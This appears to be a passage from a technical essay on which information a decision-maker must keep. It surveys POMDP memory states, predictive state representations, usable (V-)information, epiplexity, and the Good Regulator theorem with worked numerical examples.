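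If the agent starts out thinking the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, it can reach only five beliefs, and each has its own memory state. The controller therefore encodes the belief without storing any probabilities. Two beliefs share a memory state only if the agent can start with a different belief. For example, an agent that is 97% sure of the tiger's location and one that is 99% sure should both open the other door, so one memory state can serve for both. But their expected rewards are 6.7 and 8.9, so the reward can't be predicted from this memory state alone, and the memory is not an information state. An information state is enough for acting optimally, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

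Many learning systems use what *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) calls an agent state, a memory that they can update without a model of the world. A common choice is a window of recent observations and actions, which in general is not an information state. In the tiger problem, a window of two sounds contains "right, right" both when those are the only sounds so far and when an earlier "left" has dropped out. The belief that the tiger is on the right is 0.97 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, where opening a door is a mistake. Sinha and Mahajan show that when the memory is not an information state, an agent can sometimes do better by randomising or by changing its rule over time.

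### Predictions in place of hidden states

Computing a belief state requires a list of hidden states and their probabilities, which a learner may not have. As *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, predictive state representations avoid this requirement by using only quantities the agent can observe. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) defines a test as a sequence of future actions and observations. The test succeeds if the agent takes those actions and sees those observations. A core set is a set of tests whose success probabilities determine those of every other test. The agent's state is the list of success probabilities for the tests in the core set.

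For a part that doesn't wear, an agent needs to remember only one number, the probability q that the next result is positive. If the probability of a fault is b, then q = 0.2 + 0.6b, and the probability that the next two results are both positive is 0.64b + 0.04(1 − b) = q − 0.16. The new q is (q − 0.16)/q after a positive result and 0.16/(1 − q) after a negative one. Starting from 0.5, a positive gives 0.68 and a negative gives 0.32. The agent can apply these formulas without any concept of a fault.

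In linear versions, every test's probability is a weighted sum of the core tests' probabilities. The probabilities of success can be arranged in a table with a row for each test and a column for each history. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) identifies the smallest number of core tests with the rank of this table, which is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. For the part, the rank is 2, and the core tests are "the next result is positive" and an empty test that always succeeds. A POMDP with n hidden states never needs more than n core tests, because each test's probability is a weighted sum of the n beliefs. However, according to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), no POMDP with finitely many states can model some systems that have a finite core set.

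A predictive state can omit information that matters for decisions. If the testing device breaks after the second test, as in an earlier example, the first two results no longer help predict later ones, but the best verdict on the part still depends on them. Requiring the state to predict the reward as well solves this problem.

### Models that preserve only values

A planning agent also needs a model of what its actions will do, and the model can leave out even more than the memory. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) compares models by their Bellman updates. For a policy and a function v that gives each state a value, the Bellman update is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for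 every policy-function pair.

For instance, suppose the next state is equally likely to have value 0 or value 10. A model that always predicts a third state with value 5 gives the same update, although its prediction is never correct. If a second function assigns the three states values of 0, 10 and 8, the true update uses an average of 5 and the model uses 8, so the two are no longer equivalent. Adding functions rules out more models. If the set contains every function, only models with the true transition probabilities under the chosen policies remain. Similarly, more representations are sufficient for one loss than for all losses.

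Grimm argues that this principle underlies the success of several systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to plan in board games and Atari games without knowing the rules. Such a model need not reconstruct the screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticizes classical methods for training a model without regard to how the agent will use it, which may waste capacity on irrelevant detail. Leaving out detail works only while the task stays the same, because a new reward may require what the model left out.

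### Approximate information states

A learned memory will rarely meet the two conditions exactly, so Subramanian and colleagues allow an error in each. After every history and for every action, the reward predicted from the memory must be within ε of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution of the next memory must be within δ of the true one. An agent that plans as if these predictions were correct then loses a limited amount of value compared with the best agent that has the full history.

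With rewards and predicted rewards between 0 and 1, no discounting, and δ in the usual units of total variation (half the units in their paper), the theorem gives

loss of total reward over T steps ≤ 2Tε + T(T − 1)δ

The proof adds up errors from the last step backwards. Let α be the largest error in the agent's estimates of value with k steps left. One more step adds at most ε from the reward. It also adds at most kδ from the wrong distribution over the next memory, because the remaining k steps can change the total by at most k. So the error with k + 1 steps left is at most α + ε + kδ, and the error over all T steps is at most Tε + T(T − 1)δ/2. The bound on the loss is twice this, because the agent may underestimate the value of the best action and overestimate the value of the one it chooses.

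If both errors are 0.001, the limits are:

| Steps | Limit on the loss | Largest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps the guarantee rules out no possible loss. The quadratic growth is real, because a small prediction error can affect all later rewards. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and has a 0.001 chance per step of breaking down permanently. The risk lowers the expected total by about 0.045 over 10 steps and by about 4.8 over 100. An agent whose memory dropped the warning signs could lose nearly that much by choosing this machine over a safe one that earns almost 1 per step.

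With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon, and the bound's term for prediction error grows with its square. Subramanian and colleagues compare this with two earlier bounds that grow with the cube, one for merged states and one for approximate beliefs. Their theorem also bounds the loss from rounding beliefs. If an agent rounds a belief over ten states to multiples of 1/5,000, the belief changes by at most about 0.001 in total absolute difference. For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is then at most 0.56 out of a possible 10.

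An agent can learn such a memory from data by training it to predict rewards and its own next value. The guarantee requires the prediction errors to be small after every reachable history, but training usually controls only their average over the histories in the data. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) uses the theory to bound the loss from treating an estimate of the state as the true state, and *AURA* (2026) adapts the two conditions to robots with a fixed amount of memory.

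### Unknown environments and learned world models

An information state averages over whatever the agent doesn't know. Xu (2026), in *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, instead considers each possible environment separately. A memory is Bellman-sufficient if, in each environment, it determines the available actions, the distribution of the next observation, the loss, and, together with the new data, its own next value. The full history always qualifies, and a smaller memory may also qualify.

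This condition alone does not ensure that a learner remembers enough. Even an empty memory satisfies it for repeated tests of a part that doesn't wear, because once we fix whether the part is faulty or sound, earlier results don't help predict later ones. But an agent that doesn't know whether the part is faulty needs the earlier results to find out. Xu therefore adds separate requirements for calculations that average over environments, including that the memory preserve the posterior of a chosen quantity, such as which action is best.

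*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) compares what researchers require of learned world models, which predict how an environment will change as an agent acts. Kim organises the comparison around three propositions, all restating known results. The first is that an exact belief state and a correct model are together enough to predict observations and to plan for any reward that depends on the hidden state. Whether trained networks contain such beliefs is an empirical question. The second is that a state can be good enough for prediction but not for control, as with the broken testing device.

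According to the third, a model that predicts passive recordings well may be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose operators slow a machine whenever it vibrates, and vibration often precedes a breakdown. A model trained on records of speed and breakdowns alone would learn that slow machines tend to break down, and an agent using it might keep a vibrating machine at full speed. Predictive state representations avoid this problem by definition, because the actions in a test are interventions by the agent. Kim proposes detecting the problem in a learned model by changing the actions in held-out data and checking the model's predictions against what then happens.

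## Information that a bounded decision-maker can use

A belief state supports good decisions only if the agent can compute it and work out which action it favours. Blackwell's theorem assumes the agent can do both. For an agent with limited time, a sufficient representation may be worth no more than one that carries no information, and processing it may greatly increase its value.

### An encrypted state

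A one-way permutation is a one-to-one function f on strings of n bits that is easy to compute and hard to undo. Some algorithm computes f in time at most polynomial in n, but every polynomial-time algorithm that tries to recover x from f(x) succeeds with a probability that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and the reciprocal of every other polynomial. Nobody has proved that one-way permutations exist, but we will assume that one does.

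Let the state S be a random n-bit string, and let the agent keep T = f(S). Since f is one-to-one, T determines S, so T is sufficient and the posterior given T puts probability 1 on the true string. An agent with unlimited time can apply f to every string until it finds the one that gives T. For n = 256, this could take 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77. A polynomial-time agent that has to name S will almost never succeed, just like an agent with no data.

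T might still reveal part of S, since a one-way permutation can copy half of its input unchanged and scramble only the rest. Goldreich and Levin (1989) constructed a decision in which seeing that part doesn't help. The agent also sees a second random string, which marks some positions in S, and must guess whether S has an odd number of 1s at those positions. With unlimited time the agent is always right, but in polynomial time its error rate is at best negligibly below the 0.5 it would get by tossing a coin.

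Decrypting T would make the decision easy, although processing can never increase T's mutual information with the state. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information more usable without adding any. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) extends the value of information to include gains from better computation. A faster computer or learning a better algorithm can raise an agent's expected utility, just as a new observation can. The paper calls the gain from learning a better algorithm the value of conversation.

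### Predictive V-information

To measure what an agent can use, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the agent to a class V of predictors. Each predictor turns the data into a probability distribution for the state. Let H_V(S | T) be the lowest expected log loss that predictors in V can attain or approach when they see T:

H_V(S | T) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(S given T)]

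Let H_V(S) be the corresponding loss without data. The V-information from T to S is the improvement:

I_V(T → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | T)

The class V must allow the agent to ignore its data. If a predictor in V gives some forecast for one input, V must also contain a predictor that gives the same forecast for every input and when there is no input. V-information is then never negative on average. It can still be negative for a single example if a model would have predicted that example better without the data (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026).

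If V contains every predictor, V-information equals mutual information, which is the value of information under log loss. If V contains only normal distributions with variance 1/2 and a mean that is linear in the data, V-information is the amount of variance that a linear regression explains. Unlike mutual information, V-information can change when the two variables swap roles. For example, if f is a one-way permutation and V contains only polynomial-time predictors, x has high V-information about f(x), but f(x) has little about x.

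A small example shows how processing can create V-information. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let S be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The two bits determine S, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. Let V be the class of logistic predictors, for which the log-odds of S = 1 are linear in the data:

L(x₁, x₂) = a + bx₁ + cx₂

With g(z) = log(1 + e^z), the log loss is g(L) when S is 0 and g(−L) when S is 1. The average over the four equally likely inputs is

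¼ × [g(L(0,0)) + g(−L(0,1)) + g(−L(1,0)) + g(L(1,1))]

Because L is linear, L(0,0) + L(1,1) = L(0,1) + L(1,0), so the four arguments of g add up to zero. Since g is convex, its average over them is at least g(0) = log 2, or 1 bit. An agent with no data attains the same loss by always forecasting 0.5, so the V-information is zero.

If the exclusive-or is computed first and the predictor receives only that bit, Z, then log-odds of −5 + 10Z give a loss of 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is the full 1 bit. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input alongside x₁ and x₂ also gives 1 bit, because S = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

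A linear rule can improve some decisions even when V-information is zero. The rule "guess 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1" is right for three of the four inputs, which lowers the error rate from 0.50 to 0.25. This advantage doesn't show up under log loss because a logistic predictor that follows the rule has to be most confident at (1, 1), the one input where it is wrong. For an unlimited agent, zero mutual information rules out a benefit in any decision. When the agent is restricted to a class of predictors, whether the inputs help depends on the loss as well as the class.

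The choice of class can also reverse a ranking. Compare the two raw bits with a noisy copy of their exclusive-or that is wrong 10% of the time:

| Information about S, in bits | Two raw bits | Noisy exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted predictors | 1 | 0.53 |
| Logistic predictors | 0 | 0.53 |
| Logistic predictors with products of inputs | 1 | 0.53 |

The noisy copy is a garbling of the raw bits, so by Blackwell's theorem it is no more valuable than they are in any decision. But an agent restricted to logistic predictors is better off with the noisy copy. The same limit applies to probes of trained networks, because a representation that encodes its target in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with the target but little usable information about it (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026).

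Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that the class limits the time needed to run a predictor but not the time needed to find it. Suppose a message is encrypted with a fixed secret key. A class of moderately sized neural networks may contain one with the key built into its weights, so the V-information is high even if no feasible training run would find that network. Xu and colleagues regard the explicit choice of class as an advantage, partly because it makes estimation easier. For typical classes, the error of an estimate from N samples shrinks as 1/√N, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate from high-dimensional data.

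### Sufficient and minimal for a class

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, define sufficiency relative to a class V of predictors. A representation is V-sufficient if no other representation has more V-information about the target. Equivalently, some predictor in V can use it to achieve the lowest loss possible for V with any representation. In the example, the exclusive-or is sufficient for logistic predictors, but the pair of raw bits is not, although it is sufficient in the ordinary sense.

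Dubois and colleagues' version of minimality concerns learning from a limited sample. A V-sufficient representation is V-minimal if predictors in V cannot tell apart examples with the same target. They test this by giving such examples arbitrary labels and measuring the V-information about those labels, which must be zero.

Suppose an agent keeps X₁ together with the exclusive-or, and its training data include only cases with X₂ = 0. X₁ equals the target in all of those cases, so a predictor that relies on X₁ fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever X₂ = 1, which is half the time. An agent that keeps only the exclusive-or cannot make this mistake. In general, for finite data and log loss, and assuming the input determines the target, Dubois and colleagues prove that if a representation is V-sufficient and V-minimal, every predictor in V that fits the training data as well as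 possible also attains the best achievable expected loss on new data. In tests on 562 networks, generalisation was highly correlated with how close a network's hidden representation was to V-minimal.

If the class of predictors is unrestricted and the input determines the target, these definitions reduce to ordinary sufficiency and minimality. They describe a good representation for a given class of predictors, but they place no limit on the encoder and so ignore how hard it is to produce that representation. For the encrypted state, the decrypted string is V-sufficient even for very simple predictors, but an agent that cannot decrypt the state has no way to produce it.

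*Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018) uses the similar term "computational sufficiency" to describe a statistic from which one can compute the result of every procedure in a chosen collection. For example, if an analyst will compute only means and variances, the sample size, the sum and the sum of squares are enough, whatever distribution produced the data. The term has little to do with running time.

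### Epiplexity

V-information requires a target. Finzi and colleagues instead ask how much structure an observer with limited time can learn from data when nobody has specified a later task. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the possible data, and that can also generate samples, within a time limit. Among these they choose the program P that minimises

length of P in bits + E[−log₂ P(X)]

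The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the regularities worth describing. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a truly random one. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, the output's Shannon entropy is at most k. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity is close to a constant, so it looks almost entirely like noise to them.

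They also prove that the order of the data matters. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y = f(X) for a one-way permutation f. An observer that predicts X first needs about n bits for X and almost none for Y. If it predicts Y first, it needs about n bits for Y, and the number of additional bits it needs for X grows faster than any multiple of log n. This is because an observer could try to invert f by sampling X from its own model given Y. The chance of success is the average probability that the model gives to the true X, which must be negligible because f is one-way. The expected number of bits needed for X given Y is at least −log₂ of that average probability.

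In one experiment, language models learned to predict the state of a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that all follow the same local rule, after 48 steps. The models learned one rule quickly, with low epiplexity, and could not predict a second, whose output looked like noise. On a third, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. In another experiment, models trained on chess games with the final board placed before the moves had higher loss, but also higher epiplexity, than models trained with the moves first. After further training, both did equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first models were significantly better at evaluating positions.

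Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it. An agent therefore cannot tell from epiplexity what to keep for a given decision. Epiplexity also depends on the time limit. More computing usually reveals more structure and so raises epiplexity, but in a further automaton experiment epiplexity suddenly fell once a model had enough computing to simulate the rule step by step, because the model then needed only a short program.

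Nobody can search all programs, so the measurements rely on neural networks. The simpler estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. It is typically several times larger than the result of a more rigorous method. The two usually rank datasets similarly, but Finzi and colleagues say this need not hold in general. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and can be used to train a representation directly.

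### When more data make an agent worse off

Finzi and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time model that predicts a one-way function accurately in the forward direction can satisfy Bayes' theorem. An agent that relies on such a model must act on something other than the correct posterior, and additional data can then make its decisions worse.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives a general test for an agent with a fixed rule. More informative data can hurt the agent exactly when its expected loss, as a function of the correct posterior, is not concave, or equivalently when its expected reward is not convex. More informative data cannot hurt an agent that always picks the best action, because its expected reward is the maximum of several linear functions and is therefore convex.

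An example from *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, by the economist Mark Whitmeyer, shows how data can hurt an agent that doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Acting earns 20 in state 1 and loses 30 in state 0, and doing nothing earns 0. The states are equally likely at the start, and the agent should act if the probability of state 1 exceeds 0.6. Suppose the data lead to a correct posterior of either 0 or 0.5625. A Bayesian never acts on these data and earns 0. An agent that overreacts, and believes 0.625 when it should believe 0.5625, acts in that case and loses 1.67 on average. Without the data, it would have done nothing and earned 0.

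An agent that underreacts never does worse than with no data, but it can still lose from having more. Suppose its belief moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior:

| Correct posterior | Agent's belief | Expected reward for acting | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −30 | No |
| 0.625 | 0.5625 | 1.25 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 7.50 | Yes |
| 0.875 | 0.6875 | 13.75 | Yes |

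With a coarse experiment, the correct posterior is 0 with probability 1/3 and 0.75 with probability 2/3, so the agent earns 5.00 on average. A finer experiment splits the 0.75 posterior into 0.625 and 0.875, each with probability 1/3. The agent now misses the opportunity at 0.625 and earns 4.58 on average. Its reward function fails the convexity test because its reward at 0.75 is 7.50, which exceeds the 6.875 average of its rewards at 0.625 and 0.875.

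Whitmeyer's theorem concerns rules under which the agent's belief depends only on the correct posterior. Among these, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts in any decision and that every increase in information helps in at least one. To see why, suppose a rule replaces a correct posterior x with a different belief y. Choose a decision in which two actions are equally good at y but not at x. If posteriors very close to x lead to beliefs other than y, a tiny change in the data can switch the agent's action and make its expected reward jump. If more information never hurt, expected reward would be a convex function of the correct posterior, and a convex function cannot jump in the interior of its domain. Some additional data must therefore be harmful.

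The rule can avoid the jump only by replacing every posterior near x with exactly y. With three or more states, it then has to do the same to every posterior that leaves all states possible, so the agent ignores almost everything it observes. With two states, an agent could instead update correctly, then replace any belief below 0.1 with 0.1 and any above 0.9 with 0.9. Above 0.9 it keeps the action that is best at 0.9, whose expected reward is linear in the true posterior, so its reward function stays convex. More information never hurts this agent, but the agent gains nothing from distinguishing 0.95 from 0.99, so the rule fails the second requirement.

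The result extends to two broader classes of rules, provided that uninformative data leave the prior unchanged, but it does not cover every rule. Whitmeyer constructs a rule other than Bayes' rule that meets both requirements, with limits like 0.1 and 0.9 that widen as the experiment becomes more informative. This exception matters for bounded agents because the error of an approximate calculation may well depend on the experiment as well as on the correct posterior. If we judge each action by the agent's own beliefs, rules that scale and shift every posterior in the same way also qualify, even though they are consistently biased.

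### Cheap garblings and cheap rules

The easy half of Blackwell's theorem still holds when garblings and decision rules must both run in polynomial time. If a fast procedure garbles P into Q, an agent with P can run it and then apply any fast rule for Q, and the total time is still polynomial. An agent with a fixed time budget, however, needs enough time for both steps. *Computationally efficient reductions between some statistical models* (Lou, Bresler and Pananjady, 2024) describes how statisticians also use the contrapositive. If a fast procedure turns P into Q, and no fast rule can estimate a parameter from P, then no fast rule can estimate it from Q.

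A bounded decision-maker needs a garbling that it can compute quickly, not just one that exists. For example, the encrypted state can be garbled into the plain one, but not quickly. Lou and colleagues also give two experiments that are close in Le Cam's distance, but under standard conjectures about which problems are hard on average, no polynomial-time procedure turns one into the other.

A bounded agent may be unable to use a sufficient statistic even when nothing is encrypted. *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics* (Montanari, 2014) studies models of many interacting bits, where each bit has an unknown parameter that makes it more or less likely to be 1. The interactions are known, so the bits' averages over the samples are sufficient for the parameters. Yet for some of these models, no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the parameters from the averages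 unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists consider false. This is because such an algorithm could be used to approximate the model's normalising constant in polynomial time, which is also impossible unless RP = NP.

Estimation is easy with the full data because each sample shows a bit together with the bits that influence it. Given those other bits, the bit's log-odds are its parameter plus a known amount. In the classical argument for sufficiency, an agent that has kept only the averages generates a new dataset with the same averages and uses that instead. The distribution of the data given the averages doesn't depend on the parameters, so the agent knows what to sample from, but the sampling can be intractable. A bounded agent may therefore need to keep data that a sufficient statistic would discard.

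The harder direction of the theorem, which infers a garbling from a comparison of decision values, still holds in a weaker form. In Börgers's game between a critic and an imitator, suppose the critic can use only losses that are easy to compute, and the imitator can mix garblings that are also easy to compute. If the imitator can match each mixture of these losses, the minimax theorem again gives a single mixture of garblings that matches them all, and a moderate number of garblings drawn from that mixture approximates it well. The resulting imitation may have a different distribution from Q, but the two differ by at most a small margin on any easily computed test.

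Cryptographers use the same argument to simulate a short piece of leaked data. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) gives a corrected bound for a theorem by Jetchev and Pietrzak. Under this bound, the simulator's size is proportional to s × 2^(4ℓ)/ε⁴, where s is the size of the tests it must pass, ℓ is the number of leaked bits and ε is the margin. For one leaked bit and a margin of 0.1, the factor multiplying s is 160,000, up to a constant.

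An experiment may contain a great deal of information even if an efficiently computable garbling can imitate it in this weaker sense. Suppose the data are a truly random string of 256 bits if a part is sound, and the output of a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed if it is faulty. An agent with unlimited time can check whether any seed produces the string, and will almost never be wrong about the part. If the generator is secure against every test that a bounded agent can run, that agent can discard the string and lose almost nothing in any decision about the part, provided the possible losses are moderate, even though what it keeps is far from sufficient.

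## When an optimal regulator must store the posterior

Blackwell's theorem identifies the data that an agent can discard without loss. A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, appears to go further and show that a successful agent must be a model of its environment. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that any regulator that is both successful and simple must build a model, and as a corollary that a brain must learn by forming models. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, counts more than 1,700 citations of their paper and notes a continuing debate over whether it proves the claim in its title.

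### What Conant and Ashby proved

A system produces a state s with a fixed probability, and a regulator responds with an action a, possibly chosen at random. Together, s and a determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the Shannon entropy of the outcome, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

Their main lemma is that in any given state, an optimal regulator randomises only among actions that lead to the same outcome. Suppose a regulator sometimes causes one outcome in some state and sometimes another. Moving probability from the outcome that is less common overall to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. For example, if three outcomes have overall probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits, and moving 0.1 from the second to the first lowers it to 1.37.

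Any remaining randomness in the regulator's choice of action has no effect on the outcome, so the regulator can use one action for each state. In the theorem, "being a model" means only that the regulator's action is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be equally successful, but describe them as unnecessarily complex.

### Objections and first repairs

Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a function of the state can be trivial. A regulator that copies its input counts as a model of even the most complicated system, and so does one that takes the same action in every state. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. No regulator can reliably keep them clean, but one that does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it qualifies as a good regulator. Another reader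 replied that Conant and Ashby had explicitly defined success as low entropy and never claimed that this meant a desirable outcome.

The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the state as input, so it never has to infer the state from data. Wentworth removes this assumption and replaces entropy with expected utility. The data affect an action's expected utility only through the posterior. An optimal agent that does not vary its actions needlessly therefore takes the same action after any two observations with the same posterior, as if it had kept only the posterior.

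Wentworth left open whether this also holds for entropy, and Harwood (2025) proved that it does in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Entropy is harder because the regulator cannot treat each observation separately. If one observation allows only outcome 1 and another allows outcome 1 or 2, the regulator should cause outcome 1 after both, even though outcome 2 would be just as predictable given the second observation.

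Harwood stresses that all of these results are behavioural, meaning they relate an agent's inputs to its outputs. A table that lists an action for every possible observation satisfies them without computing a posterior.

### A memory between two inputs

To reach a conclusion about something inside the agent, Wentworth adds a bottleneck. The agent observes X and stores a memory M = M(X), after which X is no longer available. A later input Y selects one of several decision problems, which Wentworth calls games, and the agent chooses its action from M and Y alone. Y is independent of the state and the data, so any game can follow any observation. The result needs four conditions:

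- *Optimality.* The agent acts optimally in every game that can occur.
- *Two stages.* Y arrives after the agent has stored M, and X can influence the action only through M.
- *Minimality.* M contains as little information as optimal action allows.
- *Rich games.* If two observations lead to different posteriors, some game requires different actions after them.

Under these conditions, M groups the observations exactly as the posterior does:

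M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(s | x) = P(s | x′) for every state s

Suppose first that x and x′ lead to different posteriors. Because the games are rich, some game requires different actions after x and x′. If M had the same value for both, the agent would take the same action in that game, since it has access to X only through M. That action would be wrong after one of them, which contradicts optimality. M must therefore have different values for x and x′.

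Now suppose x and x′ lead to the same posterior. Then, in every game, each action has the same expected loss after x as after x′, so a single plan is optimal for both. A memory that distinguished them would contain information the agent doesn't need, which contradicts minimality.

Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming that the optimal action is always unique. If ties are possible, the richness condition should require a game in which no single action is optimal after both observations.

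In the two-test example, two games from earlier are enough. In the first, a false alarm has a loss of 3, so the agent should declare a fault when the probability of a fault is above 3/4. In the second, a missed fault has a loss of 4, so the threshold is 1/5.

| Number of positives | Posterior of a fault | Verdict if false alarms are costly | Verdict if missed faults are costly |
|---|---|---|---|
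| Two | 0.941 | Faulty | Faulty |
| One | 0.5 | Sound | Faulty |
| None | 0.059 | Sound | Sound |

The three posteriors require three different plans, so M needs three values. The two orders of a split result lead to the same posterior and plan, so a minimal M assigns them the same value.

M is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* calls the result a corollary of the known fact that the posterior is the smallest summary that keeps all the information about the state, and Wentworth partly agreed. But the repair adds that an agent whose only aim is to act well has a reason to keep that summary, because it has to prepare without knowing which game will be chosen.

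### Dropping the conditions one at a time

An agent that need not be exactly optimal can merge posteriors with very little added loss. Suppose that 99% of the time Y selects the game with a high loss for false alarms. An agent that stores only whether both tests were positive is optimal in that game. In the other game its expected loss is 0.50 instead of 0.26, so its average shortfall is only 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0024. Results about imperfect agents therefore have to relate the shortfall to what the agent retains.

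The two-stage condition fails if the agent learns which game it will play before it compresses the data. One bit is then enough, because the agent can store just its decision. The condition also fails if the agent can return to the original data later. For example, a program that keeps complete logs can leave M empty and reread the logs once it knows which game it will play.

Without minimality, M could be the full record, which determines the posterior but also includes details such as which test was positive. Many real systems keep more than the posterior because storage is plentiful. One reader of Wentworth's post suggested applying the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as X, the trained weights as M and each new input as Y. Another took the theorem as strong support for the view that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their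 environments. Wentworth replied that any application would need a careful match between the parts of the network and the variables in the theorem. Ordinary training also doesn't directly minimise the information in the weights, and trained networks are rarely optimal. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) dismisses the original theorem for networks on similar grounds, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

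If the games are not rich, the agent can merge any posteriors that no game separates. With only the costly false alarms, it is enough to store whether both results were positive. Adding games doesn't necessarily make the set rich. In the earlier case, one bit was enough for every false-alarm loss between 1 and 16. But a single game with a strictly proper loss is rich by itself. The agent then has to store the posterior even if it knows the game in advance, but only because the posterior is the answer it has to give.

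### The connection to Blackwell's order

Wentworth's theorem identifies the smallest memory that is optimal in every game. *Natural Abstraction* (paulom, LessWrong, 2023) compares all possible memories, including lossy ones, and obtains two versions of Blackwell's order.

In the first version, the loss can depend on any detail of the data X. A memory M is then at least as good as another memory M′ for every loss exactly when the agent could generate M′ from M with noise that doesn't depend on X. In the second version, the loss depends on X only through a system S, whose distribution given X is P(s | x). The comparison then involves only the tables

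P(m | s) = Σ over x of P(m | x) × P(x | s)

A memory M is at least as good as a memory M′ for every loss on S exactly when the table for M′ is a garbling of the table for M. This is Blackwell's theorem with S as the state and the memory as the experiment, and the proof again uses a separating hyperplane. This order ignores differences in the data that have no bearing on S, so more memories are comparable in it.

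Whether the number of positive tests is a better memory than the first test's result depends on what can affect the loss. If only the fault matters, the number is better, because the first test's result has the same probabilities, given the fault, as a garbling of the number. If the loss can also depend on the data, neither memory is better in every problem, because an agent that must say whether the first test was positive needs that test's result.

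The post also proves that a rich set of games always exists. For two different posteriors p and q, let the agent choose between two actions with these rewards in state s:

action 1: p(s) / ‖p‖  action 2: q(s) / ‖q‖

Here ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Under p, action 1 has expected reward ‖p‖, and action 2 has a lower one by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under q the order reverses. For the posteriors after two positives and after one, the expected rewards are:

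| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two positives (0.941 faulty, 0.059 sound) | 0.943 | 0.707 |
| One positive (0.5, 0.5) | 0.530 | 0.707 |

One game for each pair of posteriors is therefore enough, so a finite system needs only finitely many games. A collection that works for every system is much larger, because it has to come arbitrarily close to every game.

If the memory has fewer values than there are distinct posteriors, no memory of that size is best for every loss. In the two-test example, the best single bit to store differs between the two games above. Even under one fixed loss, making the memory slightly larger can change the best choice to something unrelated. In an example from the same post, an agent sees a uniformly random cell of a grid with three rows and four columns. It later earns 4 for naming the correct row or 5 for naming the correct column. With three memory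 values, it should store the row and earn 4, since storing columns would earn at most 3.75 on average. With four values, it should store the column and earn 5. The row and the column have no mutual information, so the four-value memory contains no information about the row.

### Whether the memory contains the posterior

Wentworth concludes that M must store exactly the posterior, though the encoding can vary. In paulom's view this conclusion is too strong, because the values of M are arbitrary labels and different systems can have the same optimal M.

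Suppose both tests are correct with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. Two positives now give odds of 81 to 1, so the three posteriors are 0.988, 0.5 and 0.012. The number of positives is still the smallest optimal memory, and it groups the observations as before. If the agent labels the three groups "red", "green" and "blue", an observer who sees only which observations get which label cannot tell whether "red" stands for a posterior of 0.941 or 0.988.

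How much of the missing information the agent's policy supplies depends on the games. In the two games above, the agent's verdicts are the same for both test accuracies. They show only that the posterior is above 0.75 for "red", between 0.2 and 0.75 for "green", and below 0.2 for "blue". M and the policy together therefore do not determine the posterior, even though Wentworth's richness condition holds.

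Now suppose the later input can select any threshold t between 0 and 1, with a loss of 1 − t for a missed fault and t for a false alarm. An agent whose memory is "red" declares a fault whenever t is below 0.941 if it used the less accurate tests, or below 0.988 if it used the more accurate ones. The two agents therefore give different verdicts at t = 0.96, and an observer can find an agent's posterior by finding the threshold where its verdict switches. The post's claim that M and the policy together determine the posterior is about an agent like this, which acts optimally under every possible loss.

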